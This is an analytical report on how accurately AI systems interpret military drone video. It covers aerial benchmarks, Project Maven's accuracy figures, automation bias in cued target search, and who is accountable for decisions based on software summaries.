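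A tester can measure misses directly by planting clips of real or staged events in the footage and counting how many the software flags. Nobody has to watch the discarded video, because the tester already knows where the planted clips are. If the software flags 45 of 50 planted clips, its estimated recall is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 78 to 97 per cent. If it flags all of 300, its recall for clips of that kind is at least 99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Planting 300 clips therefore gives far more information about recall than checking 300 random clips from the discarded footage.

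The result applies only to events like the planted ones. If the tester takes them from an archive of earlier detections, the software will probably do better on them than on other events, because somebody or something has already found them. Clips from another flight may differ in height, light or camera, and software that scores novelty could flag the sudden change of scene instead of the event. Staging events under the drone's normal route avoids that problem but costs more and produces fewer examples. In live monitoring, a planted rifle could set off a real response, so testers should use a copy of the feed that nobody is acting on.

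## How accurate are the models on footage shot from the air?

In most published tests, models interpret aerial footage less accurately than people do. They do even worse when objects are small, the drone is high or the camera points straight down. Models are often good at naming an object that someone has already pointed out, but much worse at finding it, counting others like it or telling which way it is heading. The newest models have closed part of the gap. Almost all of this evidence comes from research tests, because the few figures for fielded systems come with little or no explanation of how they were measured.

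### A comparison of 67 papers

In the broadest review, *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (October 2026), Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues combined published results from 67 papers. They looked for papers that had tested the same software under an easier and a harder condition, such as low and high altitude, and divided the score under the harder condition by the score under the easier one. For example, a detector that scores 60 from low altitude and 15 from high altitude keeps 25 per cent of its score. Both scores come from the same paper, so differences between papers in footage or scoring don't distort the ratio.

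Across 19 such comparisons, 315 of 318 results were worse under the harder condition. On one set of vehicle footage, detectors kept a median of 27 per cent of their low-altitude average precision at high altitude, and 37 per cent of their side-view score when the camera looked straight down. On another dataset, scores for extremely small objects were 34 per cent of those for objects of normal size. Software that follows a single object scored 34 per cent as high on long videos as on short ones.

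The count of 318 leaves out two comparisons in which detection improved. In footage shot over the sea, detectors scored a median of 41 per cent higher from the greatest altitudes, although the camera angle and the mix of objects also changed with altitude. On the vehicle footage, detection was 25 per cent better at night, but tracking scores fell to 70 per cent of their daytime level. Even if all 15 results from these two comparisons were improvements, about 95 per cent of the total would still have got worse, so the general direction is clear, though the size of the loss varies a great deal between datasets.

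Angelidis and colleagues chose papers that contained usable numbers, so their sample doesn't cover all the research. They also point out that researchers often write benchmark papers to expose weaknesses, so hard conditions may be over-represented. Eight of the 67 papers are preprints that no journal or conference had reviewed. The figures for altitude and object size come from reviewed studies, but those studies tested conventional detectors and trackers. The evidence that vision-language models have the same trouble with tiny objects relies more on the preprints.

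Larger models did only slightly better. Within families of vision-language models, having ten times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) raised scores by a median of 3.4 percentage points on aerial benchmarks from peer-reviewed papers and 5.8 on those from preprints. On one benchmark, the best open model scored 19.1 points below people. At 3.4 points per tenfold increase, it would have to be about 400,000 times larger to match them, though this is more an illustration than a forecast because the 3.4 figure comes from only four model families. Specialised training seems to matter more than size. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) presents a model with 0.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a drone, that roughly matches GPT-5.5 at interpreting aerial pictures. When given a description of an object, the smaller model located it correctly 67 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per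 cent for GPT-5.5.

### Why the view from above is harder

Altitude matters mainly because it reduces the number of pixels on each object:

pixels across the object = pixels across the picture × size of the object ÷ width of ground in view

Suppose a drone's camera takes a picture 4,000 pixels wide that shows a strip of ground as wide as the drone's height above it. From 30 metres, a person's shoulders, half a metre wide, span 67 pixels. From 120 metres they span 17, and the person's area in the picture is a sixteenth of what it was. At that height, a rod four centimetres thick is little more than one pixel wide, which makes it hard to tell a rifle barrel from the handle of a tool.

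Military drones such as the Reaper fly far higher than this and use powerful zoom lenses to compensate. Zooming in puts more pixels on each object but shows less of the surroundings. A sharper camera can help too, but Zhan and Yuan found that most models improved quickly as pictures went from 480 to 960 lines and much more slowly from there to 4K. They suggest that the models' image encoders can't use the extra detail.

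The camera's angle changes which parts of an object are visible. When a camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal, a standing person appears at 87 per cent of full height. At 60 degrees, the person appears at half height, and from directly overhead only the head and shoulders show. Models learn mostly from pictures taken near the ground, which show people's legs and the doors of cars. Footage shot at a shallower angle looks more like those pictures, but walls and trees hide more of the scene.

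Infrared cameras record heat instead of colour, so a red car and a white one at the same temperature look alike. A parked vehicle can also be hard to see when it is as warm as the ground. Infrared pictures usually have fewer pixels than colour ones, too. *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used infrared pictures of at most 1,280 by 1,024 pixels and colour pictures of up to 8,000 by 6,000.

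Haze scatters light and reduces contrast, more so with distance. On a day when dark objects disappear from view at 10 kilometres, about 96 per cent of the contrast remains after 100 metres of air, but only 14 per cent remains after five kilometres. Short distances may explain why Zhan and Yuan found that haze had almost no effect in tests on low-altitude pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, named marked objects correctly 95 per cent of the time in both normal and hazy pictures. That result is weak evidence of how accurate a model would be on footage from a drone several kilometres away.

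A moving camera blurs the picture. If a drone flies sideways at 15 metres a second and the shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second, the view shifts by 15 centimetres. From 120 metres with the lens described above, that blurs every object by five pixels, nearly a third of the width of a person 17 pixels wide. Software can correct for the shift between frames, but the usual correction treats the scene as flat. Angelidis and colleagues cite a test in which this correction improved all eight trackers overall but made all eight worse when an object turned a different side to the camera.

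### People and models on the same questions

*MM-UAVBench* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 5,702 multiple-choice questions about real drone pictures and video. The best model scored 55 per cent, while people who answered a tenth of the questions scored 80 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The paper's text names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model, but its results put Qwen3-VL-32B, an open Chinese model, slightly ahead.

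Wu and colleagues tested 22 general-purpose models on 18,431 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 66 per cent. Four people, who could zoom in on the pictures, scored between 92 and nearly 100 per cent on the nine kinds of task they tried. The table compares people with the best general-purpose model on each task.

| Test | Task | People | Best model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
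| Dai and colleagues | All tasks | 80% | 55% | 25% |
| Dai and colleagues | Judging what someone intends | 89% | 58% | 25% |
| Dai and colleagues | Counting, two tasks | 42% and 29% | 49% and 33% | 20% |
| Wu and colleagues | Naming a marked object | 98% | 94% | 25% |
| Wu and colleagues | Judging direction and position | 96% | 36% | 25% |
| Wu and colleagues | Combining colour and infrared | 92% | 69% | 20% |
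| Wu and colleagues | Combining two viewpoints | 99% | 70% | 20% |

The errors of direction could easily mislead a summary's reader. When a vehicle was heading towards the top of the picture, three of the models that Wu and colleagues examined said 57 to 68 per cent of the time that it was heading towards the bottom. With the same error, a summary of the invented farm video could report that the pickup was arriving when it was leaving. Dai and colleagues also describe models that confused attackers with defenders or picked the wrong person to follow.

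The models often miscount, usually by giving too low a number. When Wu and colleagues asked general-purpose models for a count without offering answers to choose from, the count was too low 67 to 90 per cent of the time. An officer who reads "about ten people" therefore has reason to suspect that there were more. Counts are least accurate in crowded scenes. In Zhan and Yuan's benchmark, UAVBench, Qwen2.5-VL counted correctly in 38 per cent of pictures with up to eight objects, but in only 3 per cent of those with more than 20.

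UAVBench has no human score, but it tests naming an object separately from finding it. On one dataset, the model Qwen-VL-Chat named 81 per cent of objects correctly when given their positions. When it had to find them itself, its average precision was about 1 per cent. Most of the open models scored below 5 per cent on most of the detection tests. These were older models, and detectors built for aerial pictures do much better. A sensible design would therefore use a detector to find objects and a vision-language model to describe them.

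These scores don't measure what share of a model's statements would be right on an ordinary flight. Wu and colleagues discarded any candidate question that more than five of eight small models answered correctly, which makes their test harder than a random sample of footage. The multiple-choice format makes the test easier, because the model can recognise the right answer among the options. Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right box around a described object 74 per cent of the time, but drew an acceptable box itself only 54 per cent of the time.

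Wu and colleagues also covered up the details needed to answer some questions. On questions that combined colour and infrared images, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored almost five points lower with four details hidden than with no picture at all. The remaining scenery apparently led it to wrong answers. Smoke or a tree can hide the same kind of detail in real footage, and the model may still write a confident description of what is left.

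Tests on video are scarcer than tests on pictures. Angelidis and colleagues checked 20 aerial benchmarks and found none that used video for every task and gave human and chance scores for each. They also cite a test on video from ground surveillance cameras in which 11 methods answered 36 to 66 per cent of questions correctly. When the methods had to mark the stretch of video that supported the answer, their choice overlapped with the correct stretch by only 3.5 to 13.6 per cent. A summary that links to its evidence could therefore be correct but link to the wrong clip.

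### The newest models

*RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent results, from November 2026. It tested 30 models on 35,491 questions about vehicles in drone pictures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 59.9 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. The best model from another developer scored 43.3. Many questions allow partial credit for near misses, so a score of 59.9 doesn't mean that Astra answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly.

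Astra scored 97 at finding the same vehicle in a picture from another viewpoint. It scored 77 at judging a vehicle's heading, where only answers within five degrees earned full credit. No model from another developer scored above 15. The weakness that Wu and colleagues found a month earlier may therefore be disappearing, since the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.4. Astra scored only 14 out of 100 at naming a vehicle's make and model from a single picture. Telling a T-72 tank from a T-90 requires that kind of distinction, although the test used civilian vehicles.

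Height and camera angle still affected the best model, Astra. Across eight tasks, it scored 15.8 points lower on pictures taken from above 80 metres than on those taken from 40 metres or below, and 11.8 points lower on pictures taken straight down than on those taken at 30 degrees.

These results probably understate what Astra can do, because Zhou and colleagues ran it on a low setting for reasoning effort. On one task, working out where the drone was in relation to a vehicle, its score on a small sample rose from 57 to 77 at the highest setting. Models can also improve a lot without getting much bigger, so the small benefit of size is no reason to expect slow progress. ACE-Brain, a model for robots, scored 15 in a version with 8 billion parameters and 43 in the next version, which has 9 billion.

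Published tests still lag behind the models in use. Zhou and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic or Google, used only still pictures and gave no human score. *Embodied-BenchClaw*, published in June 2026, gives scores of 74 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 67 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on an aerial benchmark that AI agents built. Its questions are different, so the 74 per cent doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better than Astra. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing the newest models with people who watched the same aerial *video*.

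### Maven's accuracy figures

The oldest accuracy figure for a fielded system is for Project Maven's first model, which processed ScanEagle drone video in the Middle East in December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the model identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. The Trajectory article doesn't specify whether accuracy means recall, precision or something else.

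Bloomberg reported a lower figure in 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent. Soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's figure was about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. If these are shares of tanks found, Maven would miss about 40 tanks in 100, or 70 in snow, while the soldiers would miss 16. The account describes the test material only as various types of imaging data, and it doesn't give the number of false alarms, the time the soldiers had or their score in snow.

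Some of that imagery may have come from satellites. The soldiers reportedly belonged to the 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in exercises. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes one in 2020 in which the software scanned satellite pictures and picked out a decommissioned tank for soldiers to confirm. The 80 and 60 per cent figures cover different objects, probably different imagery and perhaps different definitions of accuracy, so the drop is not evidence that Maven got worse.

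Accuracy figures describe the software alone, but in practice users can validate its labels. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the system can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour. Validating labels helps catch false alarms, but not objects the software missed.

The US geospatial agency has compared its software with people mainly by staffing, as in its former director's claim about 20 people matching a team of more than 2,000. To show that a model is at least as accurate as people, the agency would have to give both the same footage and the same amount of time, and report misses and false alarms for each. The result would still depend on the task. In the test by Dai and colleagues, some models beat people at counting, but only because people also got most of those questions wrong.

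No government, including Ukraine's, appears to have published both an accuracy figure from 2025 or 2026 for drone-video software in field use and the method used to calculate it.

### From one theatre to another

The 30 per cent figure for snow illustrates a general problem with detectors, which learn whatever separates vehicles from their background in their training pictures. Maven's training pictures were reportedly weighted towards deserts. On pale sand, a dark rectangle with a hard shadow may be enough to indicate a truck. Snow can cover the truck's outline and markings, and under a grey sky there may be no shadow. The model can then fail to identify a truck that a person would recognise at once.

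In another theatre, the enemy may also drive different vehicles or weld metal cages onto familiar ones, and the drones may carry different cameras and fly at different heights. Vehicles may be rarer, which reduces precision (the share of detections that are correct) even if the software distinguishes vehicles from other objects as well as before.

Training a model on one collection of drone pictures can do little to improve its accuracy on another. Zhan and Yuan trained a model called MiniGPT-v2 on drone pictures and then asked it to classify scenes. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 93% on test pictures from a collection it had trained on, but by less than three points, from about 83% to 86%, on a collection it had not seen. The unseen collection left less room for improvement, but a larger gain was possible, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97.5% on it. Models built for satellite pictures did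 worse on drone pictures than general-purpose models. Unlike the others, they often improved as the drone climbed, because the view became more like their training pictures.

The best remedy is to retrain the model on local footage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on their own drone pictures and raised its score from 53 to 70 per cent, above that of every general-purpose model they tested. The test pictures came from different videos in the same collections, so the result shows how much retraining helps in familiar conditions. A unit that moves to a new theatre has no local footage at first, so the software is likely to be least accurate in the first weeks, when analysts also know the area least.

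### Camouflage and decoys

Unlike weather, an opponent tries to deceive, and can change tactics after learning what the software misses. An accuracy figure measured before that change may then be badly wrong.

Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of tanks in the open and 20 per cent of tanks under nets. In a test set where one tank in ten is under a net, its overall recall is 87.5 per cent. If the enemy then puts every tank under a net, recall falls to 20 per cent, although the software is the same. Ukraine's developers have said they were still working on detecting camouflaged enemies, so average recall for "all targets" may be higher than recall for camouflaged ones.

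Detectors can miss camouflaged targets and raise false alarms on decoys. Suppose an area contains ten real tanks and 30 convincing decoys, and the detector marks 90 per cent of each. It marks nine tanks and 27 decoys, so only a quarter of its alerts are correct. The detector has hardly failed by the usual technical standard, because it was trained to find things that look like tanks. In a late 2020 exercise, the 18th Airborne Corps and a force of Marines used an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank in satellite imagery, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That was a success in the exercise, but in a war the same detection could waste a missile.

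Checking more pictures of the same vehicle helps less against decoys than against ordinary errors. A model that misreads a vehicle in one blurred picture may get it right in the next, and Astra's score for make and model rose from 14 to 26 when Zhou and colleagues combined its answers from several pictures of each vehicle. But a good inflatable tank looks like a tank in every picture, so ten detections of it are hardly better evidence than one. An analyst needs other evidence, such as whether the engine ever gets warm or whether the tank has left tracks in the mud, and a cropped picture may show neither.

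## How do people perform when software tells them where to look?

Software that marks likely targets can help people find them, but in several experiments it made no difference, and false marks sometimes made people do worse. Nearly all of these experiments left the whole picture on the screen, so people could still find what the software had missed, which someone watching only a highlight reel can't do. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers in simulations, and none of it from a fielded system.

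### What people miss without help

It is fairer to compare a summary with a tired analyst than with a perfect one. People who watch continuously for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues describe it as robust and suggest that it may depend on how rare the targets are. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) cites a simulated drone-targeting task in which people got worse at detecting threat warnings within 32 minutes. The British prison-screen experiments found a similar decline between the first hour and the second.

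Watching more feeds at once makes the task harder, though not in every test. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) describes a test at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which 24 military and civilian staff watched one-minute clips from a small drone and clicked when they saw a target such as a tank. They found about 75 per cent of the targets whether they watched one, two or four clips at once. Average false alarms rose from 1.4 with one clip to 4.8 with four, but four clips contain four times as much video, so the rate per minute of video hardly changed.

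A second experiment used five-minute simulated videos with many more vehicles. Its 18 participants found 97.5 per cent of the targets when watching one feed and 90.8 per cent when watching four. Nobody watched for more than five minutes at a time, so these tests probably understate how much an analyst misses late in a shift.

A viewer could therefore find more events in an imperfect reel than in hours of full video. Suppose a reel contains 75 per cent of the relevant events and a fresh viewer recognises 90 per cent of those. The viewer would find about 68 per cent of all the events within minutes, compared with 62 per cent for the prison watchers in their second hour. But a second viewer of the same reel cannot see the events it left out, whereas a second analyst watching the full video, even a tired one, might catch what the first missed.

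Live alerts don't offer the same relief, because someone still has to wait for them. Wohleber et al. describe an argument by Warm and colleagues that automation makes the vigilance decrement more likely because it turns people from active controllers into monitors.

### Cues on several drone feeds

In their second experiment, Carretta and colleagues also tested whether cues helped. Each video showed 250 parked vehicles, and the targets were ten sport-utility vehicles with open tailgates. Six participants had no cues. Six had a good aid, which put coloured corners around nine of the ten targets and two other vehicles. The other six had a poorer aid, which marked six targets and five other vehicles.

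The cues made no measurable difference. Participants found 95.2 per cent of the targets without cues, 94.6 per cent with the poorer aid and 94.4 per cent with the good one. They reported about the same workload with and without cues. Carretta and colleagues think this was probably because the task was so easy that people hardly needed help, and because participants had to scan every screen anyway to see the markers. They suggest trying sounds or vibrations instead. With only six people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

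The results for the poorer aid show how well people can make up for misses when they have the full video. That aid left four of every ten targets unmarked. To reach 94.6 per cent overall, participants must have found at least 86 per cent of the unmarked targets, even if they found every marked one. With four feeds, they must have found at least 74 per cent of the unmarked targets. A highlight reel made from the same detections would have shown six of every ten targets, so viewers could have found at most 60 per cent.

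### False marks and missing marks

Cues can do harm when every one of them is wrong. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) asked 12 observers to find a Scud missile launcher in 180 aerial radar images. Every image contained a launcher, a similar-looking truck and a van. The observers saw each image once without cues and once with four boxes drawn by a detector. Overall, they found the launcher in 79 per cent of images either way, but the boxes raised their average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

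The overall result hides large differences between images:

| What the boxes marked | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| No vehicles (four false alarms) | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Launcher, truck and van | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

Observers did worse when every box was a false alarm (71 per cent) than when they had no boxes (79 per cent). The boxes may not explain the whole drop, because the 79 per cent comes from all the images, while the 71 per cent comes only from those in which the detector failed, which may have been harder for people too. The groups of images do seem to have differed in difficulty, since on open ground observers did better with four false alarms than with the most accurate boxes.

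Cues can help people find more targets when they include few false alarms. In a 1986 radar experiment described by See and colleagues, people found 67 per cent of targets without cues and did no better with cues that included three false alarms per image. They found 90 per cent when there was one false alarm per image and 93 per cent when there were none.

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, compared software that marks false targets with software that misses real ones. The 140 participants, students and paid online workers, clicked on tanks in simulated grassland while software put tank icons over its detections. The software left some tanks unmarked for half the participants, and marked every tank but also some houses for the rest. The software's reliability varied from 25 to 100 per cent.

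When the software left tanks unmarked, participants' performance did not measurably suffer, even at 25 per cent reliability, because they searched for longer. Participants who saw false markers spent less time on each scene and were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those whose software left tanks unmarked, even though every tank they missed had an icon over it. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the clutter from the false markers made people give up.

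Participants could easily compensate for missing markers in this experiment. The scenes were still, nothing hid the tanks, and there was no time limit. Participants had also practised with software that was right only a quarter of the time, so they knew not to depend on it. Surveillance video is usually harder to search in all these ways, and Monfort and colleagues warn that missing markers might do more harm than false ones in a harder search.

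### Automation bias and the highlight reel

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A person may act on a wrong cue, which researchers call an error of commission, or fail to act because no cue came, which they call an error of omission. In the invented farm video, an analyst makes an error of commission by reporting a weapon because the software put a box labelled "weapon" around some irrigation pipes. An analyst who doesn't look at the yard because the software drew no boxes there makes an error of omission.

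The main risk with a highlight reel is an error of omission. The viewer can reject a clip that shows only a tractor, but can't tell that the software left out footage of children. An analyst watching live video with boxes might still notice the children, while a reel's viewer would have to open the full recording. A written summary carries the risk of both omission and commission, because the reader also can't check a word like "armed" against the picture.

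Cues can even draw attention away from things that are on the screen. Chen and Terrence (2008) report in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* that people acting as tank gunners in their previous experiment noticed significantly fewer neutral targets when cues pointed to the hostile ones. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that an AI model told to look for one thing may leave out an unexpected hazard, and that a person who trusts the model is poorly placed to notice the omission. The claim about people is an inference from earlier research, such as studies of doctors who deferred to wrong automated advice.

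A more accurate aid may make people check less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the same is true of reels, a more accurate reel will contain more of the relevant events, but viewers will be less likely to look for the events it misses.

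It is less clear how strongly this bias affects professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts on tasks that suited their work. Trained analysts may therefore question a wrong cue more often than volunteers do. Expertise helps less when the software leaves an event out of the reel, because analysts can't apply it to footage they never see.

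### How errors change the way people use an aid

Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when an alert comes, from *reliance*, carrying on as normal when none comes. In the simplest account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. If a box stays on the farm's tractor for an hour, the analyst may start ignoring boxes, including the one around the pickup. If a motorcycle passes without a box, the analyst may go back to watching the whole picture, leaving less time for other work, such as answering the ground unit's messages.

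Findings conflict on whether the two effects are separate. Chen and Terrence cite one study by Dixon and Wickens in which the effects were largely independent, and a later one by the same researchers and McCarley in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. In the experiment by Monfort and colleagues, false alarms increased compliance, since people accepted more wrong markers as the software got worse.

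Differences between people may explain some of the conflict. In Chen and Terrence's own simulation, participants did a gunner's job while operating a robot. False alarms hurt performance more among those who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, and misses hurt it more among those who rated themselves poor at it.

There is also no single level of accuracy at which an aid becomes worthwhile. Chen and Terrence cite Wickens and Dixon's analysis of earlier studies, which found that aids less than about 70 per cent reliable were worse than none. But Monfort and colleagues cite a search experiment in which software that missed 70 per cent of the targets still helped. Wickens and Dixon's threshold can't be compared directly with the Ukrainian detector's 70 per cent, which measures only recall.

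In all these experiments, people could discover what the aid had missed, and so could come to trust it less. Viewers of a summary reel usually can't discover what it left out, so they may keep relying on it heavily however much is missing.

Telling people how often an aid is wrong might correct their expectations. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, with 70 members of a university community who searched sonar images for mines. Their aid classified 83 per cent of the images correctly. It had two settings. One raised false alarms on 12 per cent of mine-free images and missed 22 per cent of the mines, while the other raised false alarms on 24 per cent and missed 10 per cent. The team told only half the participants which setting was in use and its false-alarm rate.

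The informed participants trusted the aid more and were about equally ready to report a mine at either setting. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms. But the information didn't make people better at telling mines from other objects. The aid itself didn't help either. After practice, participants were right 84 per cent of the time without it and 81 to 82 per cent with it.

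The script also wrongly described the false-alarm rate as a share of all images. Half the images contained a mine, so this made false alarms sound twice as common as they were. It would be more useful to tell people what share of alerts are right. That share was 79 per cent at the setting with more false alarms, but with the same aid it would have been less than 4 per cent if only one image in 100 had contained a mine.

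### Trained searchers through a sleepless night

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 36 active-duty service members trained to search sonar scans of the seabed for threats. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and completed four search sessions, three of them with software that circled suspected targets. The researchers designed the software to make errors at rates like those of systems in use, but didn't publish the rates.

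While rested, participants found 79.4 per cent of the main targets with cues and 78.7 per cent without. The next morning, when they were exhausted, they found 78.3 per cent with cues. Nobody searched without cues while exhausted, so there is no way to tell whether the cues protected them from fatigue. Practice may also have made up for some of the tiredness.

Participants' confidence became a slightly worse guide to whether they were right. When they were rested, a correct detection had about a 75 per cent chance of receiving a higher confidence rating than a false alarm, counting ties as half. By morning the chance was 70 per cent. This could matter because commanders use these ratings when deciding what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected threat.

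While rested, participants also accepted 27 per cent of the wrong cues they saw and rejected 22 per cent of the right ones. Their overall rate of false alarms was about the same without cues, so many of the wrongly cued objects may have looked like targets, and automation bias may not be the main reason participants accepted wrong cues.

This is the only experiment described here in which everyone had training for the task. None of the experiments compared what trained analysts found using a highlight reel or written summary of drone video with what they would have found in the full recording. Searching sonar scans resembles reviewing archived drone video because both involve a lot of material and few targets. But the objects on the seabed lie still, while a drone analyst often has to work out what people are doing over several minutes. The sonar and simulation results are good reason to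 test an aid before assuming it helps, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to drone summaries.

### Do better interfaces help?

Designers have proposed several remedies, but many tests of them measure users' impressions rather than how well they find things. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants doing drone triage rated the mental demand at 1.43 on average with an AI assistant and 2.29 without it, and they rated their trust in the assistant highly. Such ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because participants in the tank experiment trusted both kinds of software about equally even though one kind made them far more likely to miss tanks.

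One remedy is to let viewers open the surrounding footage with a click. People seem to find moving pictures easier to interpret. In another part of their first experiment, Carretta and colleagues asked participants to rate still images and 15-second videos of targets, and 22 of the 24 rated the videos higher. But participants always saw the still first, which may have made the video easier to understand, and the team didn't test whether they identified more targets with video. Surrounding footage would help most with doubtful clips and with events just before or after a clip. It wouldn't lead a viewer to an event half an hour from the nearest clip.

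Another remedy is to show how confident the software is. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue system with two confidence thresholds. If a detection passes the higher one, the drone stops and alerts the operator. If it passes only the lower one, the drone keeps scanning around the object and sends a temporary alert showing the confidence level, which the operator can check if there is time. If further scanning doesn't raise the confidence enough, the drone dismisses the detection. This is a sensible way to ration the operator's attention, but the drone could dismiss a real victim who is hard to see before anyone looks.

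The evidence that such information improves decisions is mixed. See and colleagues describe an experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty with three versions of an aid for spotting silhouettes. One named the closest matching target, another added a confidence rating, and the third listed the three closest matches. All three helped. When the aid raised few false alarms, people did best with the list, but when it raised many, they did worst with it. Most said they would prefer the confidence rating under time pressure. In a follow-up with that version, people were again more accurate than without an aid, but took about 25 per cent longer to decide.

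Neither remedy shows where the camera had a poor view. Morse, Engh and Goodrich, in *UAV Video Coverage Quality Maps and Prioritized Indexing*, address this with a map that shades the ground according to how well a drone filmed it. For each point in each frame, the software calculates:

view score = cos θ ÷ (1 + d/α)

Here d is the distance from the camera, α is a scaling constant, and θ is the angle between the line of sight and a line perpendicular to the ground. If α is 10 metres, a point 90 metres directly below the drone scores 0.1. A point at the same distance with θ at 60 degrees scores 0.05. A point hidden behind a hill scores 0.

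The software treats each score as a rough chance of detecting something there and combines the frames:

combined score = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × (1 − S₃) …

Ten frames that score 0.1 each give a combined score of 0.65. But 100 such frames, a few seconds of video, would give almost exactly 1, even though each frame looks much like the last. Morse and colleagues therefore offer a version that reduces a frame's score if another frame shows the point from a similar compass direction. Taken literally, though, its formula gives no credit to two excellent views from exactly the same direction.

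To check the single-frame score, the team showed 18 volunteers 82 frames for two seconds each. The team had inserted a figure in a red shirt and jeans into 52 of them. The correlation between the score and detection was 0.56, so the score accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in detection. Volunteers said the background behind the figure often mattered more. The team didn't test whether searchers find more with the map than without it.

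A map of this kind can direct people to what a summary left out, which a confidence rating can't do. The software can also limit the map to video that an analyst has already watched, which shows the places that the camera filmed well but the analyst hasn't seen. Gaps in time are harder to show. In the farm example, the reel's clips of the pickup might show the yard clearly, so the map would mark the yard as seen even though the reel skipped the six minutes when the children were there. Morse and colleagues also describe a version in which old views expire. If views of the yard expired after five minutes, the yard would have faded from the analyst's map before the children came out at 2:20, and the analyst could have opened the missing footage.

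## Who answers for a decision based on a misleading summary?

Officially, the commander who approves an attack is responsible for it, even if software described the target. In practice it can be hard to blame anyone, because the commander couldn't see what the summary left out, and the people who built and adjusted the software didn't order the attack. The law of armed conflict still applies to the decision, but the main US policy on military autonomy covers weapons and usually doesn't cover software that only analyses video. Most of the evidence on this question comes from laws, policies and arguments, because armed forces publish little about how software affected particular strikes.

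### Google's "non-offensive" software

In March 2018 Google confirmed that it was helping Project Maven analyse drone video. A spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that its technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". In April, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project*, the company added that it worked on only one part of the project, using object-recognition software available to any of its cloud customers.

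Google argued that the software only labelled objects such as trucks, while a person looked at the labelled images and other people decided what to do about them. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, published that June, Google wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent". Labelling a truck can serve that purpose if it alerts a patrol to an ambush, but it can also help a drone crew attack the truck.

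The employees who protested were more concerned with what the video was for. Their open letter, reprinted in South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018), objected to helping with "military surveillance – and potentially lethal outcomes". They also wrote that the company could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to third parties, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

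Outside critics described in more detail how the software could contribute to killing. EFF, a digital-rights group, reasoned that it would flag people or objects for review and that some of those reviews would lead to missile strikes. ICRAC, a committee of academics who campaign for limits on military robots, pointed to signature strikes, in which forces attack people whose behaviour fits a pattern, often without knowing who they are. Because the pattern is the reason for the attack, whoever labels the video supplies part of that reason.

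The critics were right that calling the analysis of drone video "non-offensive" doesn't separate it from attacks. Analysts' reports reach people who decide on strikes, and Google admitted in its June post that it couldn't control all later uses of its technology. "Non-offensive" therefore described the company's intention more than the video's eventual use. Human review of flagged images was a limited safeguard, because reviewers don't see what the software misses. But the employees' argument doesn't show that Google would have been to blame for a particular death. People usually bear less responsibility for what they can't control, and Google controlled neither the settings in the field nor the decision to fire.

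Google sought no further Maven contracts, and suppliers have since lost some of their freedom to set conditions on how their products are used. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. Under such a policy, a company could hardly sell video software on the condition that nobody uses it for targeting, and would find it harder to say afterwards that it hadn't foreseen that use.

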